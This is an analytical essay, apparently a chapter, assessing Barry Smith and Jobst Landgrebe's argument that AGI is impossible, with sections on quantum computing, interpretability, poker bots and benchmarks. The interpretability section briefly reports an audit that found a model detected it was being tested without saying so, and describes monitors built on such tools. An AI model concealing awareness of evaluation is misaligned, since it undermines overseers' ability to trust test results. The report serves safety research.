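Il Sole 24 Ore published its interview on 27 April 2024, twelve days after the lecture. Soldavini presented it as a parallel to the interview ChatGPT had scripted, and began by asking why AI frightens people if it cannot surpass them. Smith said the fear was misplaced. Every piece of AI software is an algorithm that turns strings of 0s and 1s into other strings, and he thought it made no sense to suppose such a thing could rule over human beings.

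This argument is weaker than the one about evil wills that he gave in 2022. The description fits all software, including the programs that fly aircraft and trade shares. What a program can do to people depends on what its output controls, and we can't learn that from the 0s and 1s. Smith accepted that unscrupulous people might use AI to gain power, but he thought this fear was exaggerated too, and he would worry more about the people than about their tools.

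Asked whether machines could learn morality, he said that they can copy some simple cases of moral behaviour, such as setting the penalties for traffic offences, but could never replace a doctor on a hospital round or, in the Italian text, a police officer directing traffic. (In the English translation the officer is dealing with an infringement, which blurs the contrast with setting penalties.) The distinction is that a penalty follows from a list of rules, while situations that no list covers keep arising on a ward or at a busy junction. But he had just counted medical diagnosis among the things that narrow AI can do, and diagnosis is a good part of a ward round. His claim that machines could never do these jobs rests on his general argument about the open world, which the examples only illustrate.

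Soldavini then raised Elon Musk's forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence as early as the following year. Smith said "Elon is great" but that Musk was wrong about this and had ignored the ups and downs in AI's history. Smith was right about the date, since even in November 2026 the best models fell short of ordinary professional standards on Epoch AI's tasks.

Smith was wrong about AI's next downturn. He said enthusiasm for large language models was already waning because companies could not always find ways to make money from them. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent nearly $10 billion, roughly ninety times its 2023 rate, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Across the industry, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart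 (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

These figures measure spending, not profit, and a bubble would also produce them. In Turin, Smith called the current phase a bubble and complained that AI was absorbing energy and investment that could go elsewhere. His underlying point about business has held up better than his forecast. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores, and suggest that work of 65 per cent quality still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. None of this affects whether AGI is possible.

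### Why quantum computers do not settle the matter

Asked whether quantum computers could give AI a sudden boost, Smith answered that physicists had been talking about a quantum computing bubble for years, and that the only existing machines were quantum annealers, which are built for a narrow class of optimisation problems. The second claim was wrong, because Google had run a programmable, general-purpose quantum processor in 2019, although machines of that type were still too error-prone for most practical work.

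His main point was that even a powerful quantum computer could compute only what is Turing-computable. It would be faster, "but nothing more". This is correct as a statement about computation. It takes $2^n$ numbers to describe the state of a quantum computer with $n$ quantum bits, and each operation changes those numbers by a known rule. An ordinary computer can store the numbers and apply the same rule. This would be impossible in practice with 300 quantum bits, which would require more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the definition of computability assumes unlimited time and memory.

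If a program takes $T$ seconds, a machine that runs $k$ times faster finishes it in $T/k$ seconds, but a program that never finishes will not finish on the faster machine either. Greater speed therefore produces answers sooner without letting computers compute any new functions.

Whether this helps Smith depends on whether intelligence is on that list. If it is not, no quantum computer will ever produce it and Smith is right, but his argument then rests on the assumption that intelligence is not computable, which he would have to prove separately. If it is, AGI needs no new class of functions, and a large increase in speed might be what was missing, since it could make a program that would have taken a million years finish in an hour. Smith's answer refutes the hope that quantum machines will escape the limits of computation, but it gives no reason to think that AGI lies outside those limits.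 By 2026 he and Landgrebe had stopped claiming that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known.

### Explaining billions of parameters

Smith would not say whether humans should always make the final decision, for instance about using lethal weapons. But he thought many of the people who have to answer such questions make the trivial mistake of accepting an AI system's decisions only if they are "explainable" to humans. He called it "nonsense" to suppose that anyone could explain how an algorithm with billions of parameters gets from an input to an output.

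Two of the teams best placed to try have since set more modest goals. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

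One tool from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder, gives partial explanations of a model's internal activity by translating it into ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together. One copy receives a list of numbers, a snapshot of the activity inside the model under study, and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot.

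In an audit of the model Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The finding is useful and did not require tracing billions of parameters. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Some researchers think the larger ambition is still viable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled largely because of fixable design faults. Even if this is right, understanding most neurons one by one would fall well short of explaining how they jointly produce an answer.

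Smith has been largely right so far about complete explanations, but he was wrong to treat them as the only kind worth having. A patient who asks why a doctor chose one drug over another wants the doctor's reasons, not an account of the doctor's neurons.

His scepticism here also weakens his remark in Turin that people who do not know how the brain works do not know how to emulate it inside computers. Engineers built language models that translate well, as they built chatbots, without first being able to explain how the models do it. Smith could fairly answer that engineers can print out every parameter of a finished model, which nobody can do for a brain. But they did not have those parameters beforehand, and they did not need a theory of how people translate. Smith has to explain why the rest of intelligence should be different. Our ignorance of the brain does not explain this, though his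 argument that past data are a poor guide to human behaviour might.

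## The 2025 debates: how certain Smith is and what would prove him wrong

In November 2025 Smith and Landgrebe debated Noah Carl and Emil Kirkegaard on the podcast of the online magazine Aporia. According to Aporia's timestamps, "Explicit vs Implicit Engineering in AI" came up within three minutes. Later topics included the evolution of intelligence from bacteria to social mammals, the limits of simulating evolution, and thermodynamics. The notes don't record who argued what, but the first topic suggests a well-known objection to the book, which Landgrebe and Smith have answered in print.

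### Building without understanding

An engineer who designs a bridge explicitly calculates beforehand how it will behave. Machine learning is implicit. Programmers choose a general form for a function, fill in its parameters $\theta$ at random, and have a computer repeat one step many times:

$$\theta \;\to\; \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the average error on the training examples, $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Eventually the error is small and the program works, although nobody wrote down the function it computes. Evolution is a more extreme case, because variation and selection produced brains without any engineer at all. So it seems that engineers can build something intelligent without first having a predictive model.

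Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is still a mathematical model, one very long equation fitted to past data. In their 2026 paper, they accept the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, but point to three limitations. The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but training may never find them. It covers only a bounded range of inputs, while new kinds keep appearing. It also assumes there is a stable function to approximate, and they think human behaviour has none.

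Landgrebe and Smith are right about what a network is, but this does not answer the objection. If a trained network counts as a model, then people can obtain models that they could never have written. The question then depends on how trained systems perform on cases unlike their training, rather than on the limits of human mathematics. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith allowed that machines can partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. A proof of impossibility would have to show how far such emulation can go.

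The second and third gaps are more serious, but they apply to brains too. Selection worked on our ancestors' surroundings and learning works on our own past, and neither has data from the future. Simon makes a related point in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). He took Landgrebe and Smith to argue that we cope with systems nobody can adequately model, so our brains cannot be coping by computing models of them. Simon objects that if "coping" means doing as well as someone with an adequate model, then we don't cope. If it means something less, a computer with poor models might cope too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument has this flaw but said it was not theirs. They still need some other reason why a machine could not cope imperfectly, as people do.

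Their 2026 paper makes this harder. They write that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. That is true, but the brain is not one either. They define intelligence as responding adequately to such environments "without any preparation", which they say brains do. An exact simulation, given a body and senses, would presumably do the same, which would make it an AGI by their definition.

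Evolution gives the objection less support than training does. It shows that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it, but not that it can arise in a computer or with resources anyone could obtain. Landgrebe and Smith say that evolution involved a vast number of interacting complex systems over billions of years, and that nobody can engineer such a process without a model of it. They add that a machine has a constant phase space, meaning a fixed set of possible states, while living things keep acquiring new ones. A computer with $n$ bits of memory does have exactly $2^n$ possible states, but this need not stop it from producing something new, just as a fixed alphabet doesn't stop people from writing new books.

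Landgrebe and Smith trace these limits to thermodynamics. In a bottle of water at perfect rest, they say, every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere, so the system is ergodic. Heating or shaking the bottle makes it non-ergodic. Organisms resemble the heated bottle because energy constantly flows through them. But heated water, like Simon's hurricanes, is still regular in some respects. At sea level, for example, it boils at about 100 degrees. The argument from thermodynamics does not establish whether intelligence is regular in the respects that matter.

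### "Greatness through bravery"

Adam Haman, a libertarian and professional poker player, released his interview with the two men on 25 November 2025. The notes for Haman Nature's *Why A.I. Will Never Rule The World* (2025) list "Certainty, greatness, and... poker?" at 33 minutes. Haman asked whether both were 100 per cent certain of the book's claims, rather than 99. In the passage that Kinsella transcribed, Smith answered with what he called a new slogan, saying that it did not matter whether they believed it 100 per cent because "you only ever achieve greatness through bravery". He added that saying "maybe we're wrong" would be rather boring, so they say that it is impossible.

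Haman laughed, and Smith was still practising the slogan, so it should not carry too much weight. But an appeal to courage is an odd answer from someone with a proof. People may need courage to defend a conjecture, but they don't need it to say that no program can solve the halting problem, because anyone who doubts that can check the argument.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought scientists should prefer bold conjectures to cautious ones, because bold conjectures rule out more and are easier to refute. "AGI is impossible" rules out a great deal, and it has provoked critics to look for the weak step in the argument, which "AGI may be harder than people think" probably would not have done. But Popper saw boldness only as a reason to test a claim, not to believe it. Anyone who makes a bold claim also has to say what would count against it.

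Smith's actual confidence also matters to his audience. The book's subtitle is "Artificial Intelligence without Fear". Precautions against AGI are a waste of money if the chance of it is zero, but probably not if the chance is one in twenty. Smith's answer to Haman suggests that he says "impossible" partly as a choice of style, though listeners may reasonably take the word as a report of what he knows.

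The 2026 paper is more careful, but it also mixes proof with statements of confidence. Landgrebe and Smith call their claim "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever be an AGI. They accept that one counterexample would refute this claim and that no number of failed machines could establish it, so they say that poor benchmark results do not vindicate them. Yet when they ask whether a learning system could stay reliable while conditions keep changing, they write only that they "remain confident" that the answer is no.

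### Poker with faces

Smith then made a testable prediction to Haman, "because I'm brave", that no machine will ever "beat people at poker where their visual element is preserved". He had explained that AI researchers have beaten people at chess, Go and many video games because these are closed systems, in which mathematics can find winning strategies. He said they had done it for poker too, but only "without visual interaction". Haman had said that, as far as he knew, nobody had even bothered trying to make a computer read its opponent.

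The rules of a closed game define every legal move and what counts as winning. When people play cards in person, anything might be a clue to a player's hand, such as a glance, a pause or the way someone reaches for chips. The rules don't list these clues, and players can fake them.

Poker was hard for machines even when they didn't have to read faces, because each player's cards are hidden. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that the game tree of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than $10^{164}$ nodes. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, used over 15 million core-hours, which would take a single processor core about 1,700 years. It used counterfactual regret minimisation, a method in which the program plays against itself repeatedly and, after each round, shifts towards the actions that would have done better.

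Libratus beat top professionals at two-player hold'em in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the players could communicate only through the size and timing of their bets. Fortune (2019) reported that Pluribus, which also learned by playing itself, had beaten professionals at six-player hold'em over 10,000 hands.

How can a program bluff without any psychology? Bluffing feels psychological, as Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* remarks, but arithmetic determines how often to do it. Suppose the pot holds $P$, and a player makes a final bet of $B$ with either an unbeatable hand or a bluff. The opponent holds a hand that beats only the bluffs. If a fraction $q$ of such bets are bluffs, calling wins $P + B$ with probability $q$ and loses $B$ otherwise. The opponent gains nothing by calling when

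$$q(P + B) = (1 - q)B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{B}{P + 2B}.$$

For a bet the size of the pot, $q$ is one third. A player who bluffs at that rate leaves the opponent no better off calling than folding.

A program that gets all such frequencies right in a two-player game is playing a Nash equilibrium strategy. If the players swap seats regularly, it cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This remains true when the players can see each other, because the machine has no facial expressions to reveal its hand and can ignore the human's. Libratus, running on a laptop opposite a professional, would presumably win as it did before. Smith's prediction, read literally, was therefore probably false eight years before he made it.

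He surely meant instead that no machine can match people at *using* what they see. Ignoring faces does cost the machine some profit. If a twitch revealed that one particular pot-sized bet was a bluff half the time instead of a third, calling it would gain half the pot on average, since $\frac{1}{2}(2P) - \frac{1}{2}P = \frac{1}{2}P$. ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I’m neither shaken nor stirred* points out that a robot at the table would also have an unfair advantage unless its makers gave it a face that twitched when it bluffed.

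A six-player game would suit Smith's purpose better, because the equilibrium guarantee does not hold for more than two players, and the humans could read each other while a machine that ignored faces could not. Someone good at reading people might then win money that the machine would otherwise have won.

It is not clear how much seeing an opponent's face helps a poker player. *Decoding social decisions from movement kinematics* cites evidence that observers can infer the value of a poker hand from subtle differences in movement. But faces can also mislead players. In *Human Wagering Behavior Depends on Opponents' Faces*, Schlicht, Shimojo and colleagues (2010) had people play a simplified poker task against faces that varied in how trustworthy they looked, and found that the faces affected their bets. Letting a face affect a bet is a mistake when the face has nothing to do with the cards,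 and a program that ignores faces never makes that mistake.

Researchers had already tried to make computers detect bluffs from players' faces before Smith and Haman spoke. For *Poker Bluff Detection Dataset Based on Facial Analysis* (2022), Feinland, Barkovitch, Lee and two co-authors labelled bluffs in 48 minutes of video from professional tournaments. They trained a neural network on more than 31,000 images of 25 players' faces and reported high accuracy for a first attempt. The sample is small and neighbouring video frames look almost identical, so high accuracy on players who were not in its training data would be much stronger evidence that the network can detect bluffs.

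ESPN, the American sports broadcaster, tried something similar during the 2026 World Series of Poker. *AI vs Your Poker Face* (Pereira, 2026), an article for Sify, describes an experimental tool that estimated players' cards from their expressions, eye movements and posture. Professionals were not convinced. Neither project had a machine play, and apparently nobody has yet staged the match Smith described.

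### How many hands it would take

Such a match would have to be long. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put a strong professional's win rate at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Suppose the machine has that edge, and assume that luck gives its results a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands. After $N$ hands, the standard error of its average is $100/\sqrt{N/100}$. For the edge to equal two standard errors,

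$$5 = 2 \times \frac{100}{\sqrt{N/100}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = 100 \times 40^2 = 160{,}000.$$

At 100 hands an hour, that is 40 weeks of full-time play. The machine would still have only a 50% chance of passing, because its measured result would fall below its true edge half the time. Making a pass nearly certain would take about 640,000 hands.

Provost and colleagues use a statistical technique called AIVAT, which would shorten the match to about 16,000 hands. It removes much of the luck from the results without biasing them, so about a tenth as many hands are needed. Pluribus's developers also used AIVAT, so their 10,000 hands were as informative as a much larger number would have been without it.

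Testing what Smith meant would take longer still. The obvious design is to run the same program with and without a camera and see whether it wins more with one. If reading faces added 2 big blinds per 100 hands to its winnings, each version would have to play about 2 million hands, or 200,000 with AIVAT. It would be quicker to show recorded hands to a machine and to professionals and compare how well they spot the bluffs.

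The poker programs that beat professionals are all narrow AI. General-purpose language models did much worse in early 2026. Provost and colleagues tested several against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program. The best one lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands and misread its own cards about 2 per cent of the time. But GPT-4, from 2023, had lost 136, about twice as much as a player would lose by folding every hand. Li and colleagues then gave newer models a library of advice written by expert players. GPT-5.5's losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands without extra training. This suggests the models already knew a fair amount about poker but had trouble applying it.

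### Two broader measures

Poker is only one game, and Smith's claim covers everything people can do. Rising benchmark scores are the usual evidence about such a wide range of abilities, but Landgrebe and Smith distrust them, and they have some good reasons. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which inflated their scores, though some of the faulty tests lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions.

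Landgrebe and Smith say they would trust a test that used continuously renewed data held out of training and resisted optimisation, and they predict that machines would fail it. But in the same discussion they say they are confident that nobody can design a test of reliability under changing conditions without developers optimising for it. If they are right, nobody can run the test that is supposed to support them. As evidence that machines already fail on unfamiliar material, they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Shojaee and colleagues, which is older than the models behind the scores below.

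ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to what they ask for. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*). It puts players into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. At launch, humans could solve every game, and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

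Smith could answer that each of these games is a closed system once the player has found the rules, and that people adapted the setup for the perfect score. The first point is weaker than it was for Go, since finding the rules is most of the task. A better answer would use the definition of intelligence that he and Landgrebe take from the philosopher Max Scheler, which requires a suitable response to a new situation, made suddenly and without trial and error. Nobody can solve these games without some trial and error, so solving them would not show intelligence in that sense in either a machine or a human.

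In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test, and about 21 per cent for two earlier models.

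That still leaves most projects below professional standard, and even a perfect score would cover only work that a client can describe in a brief and receive as a file. A low score would not settle the matter either, because people have general intelligence even though few of them could do every kind of project in the index to a professional standard. A score from one year also cannot show what nobody will ever build.

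Landgrebe and Smith have suggested more direct tests. They wrote that nobody can engineer a machine that looks after young children in a playground, or one that silences a heckler with a witty riposte. Starting with the playground would be reckless, but a comedy club could test the heckler claim fairly cheaply, with an audience that did not know which replies came from a machine. Success would not make the machine an AGI, since Landgrebe and Smith define AGI by how well it copes with the whole range of problems people face. It would show that engineers had built something Smith said they could not, and he would have to say whether answering a heckler had ever needed general intelligence.
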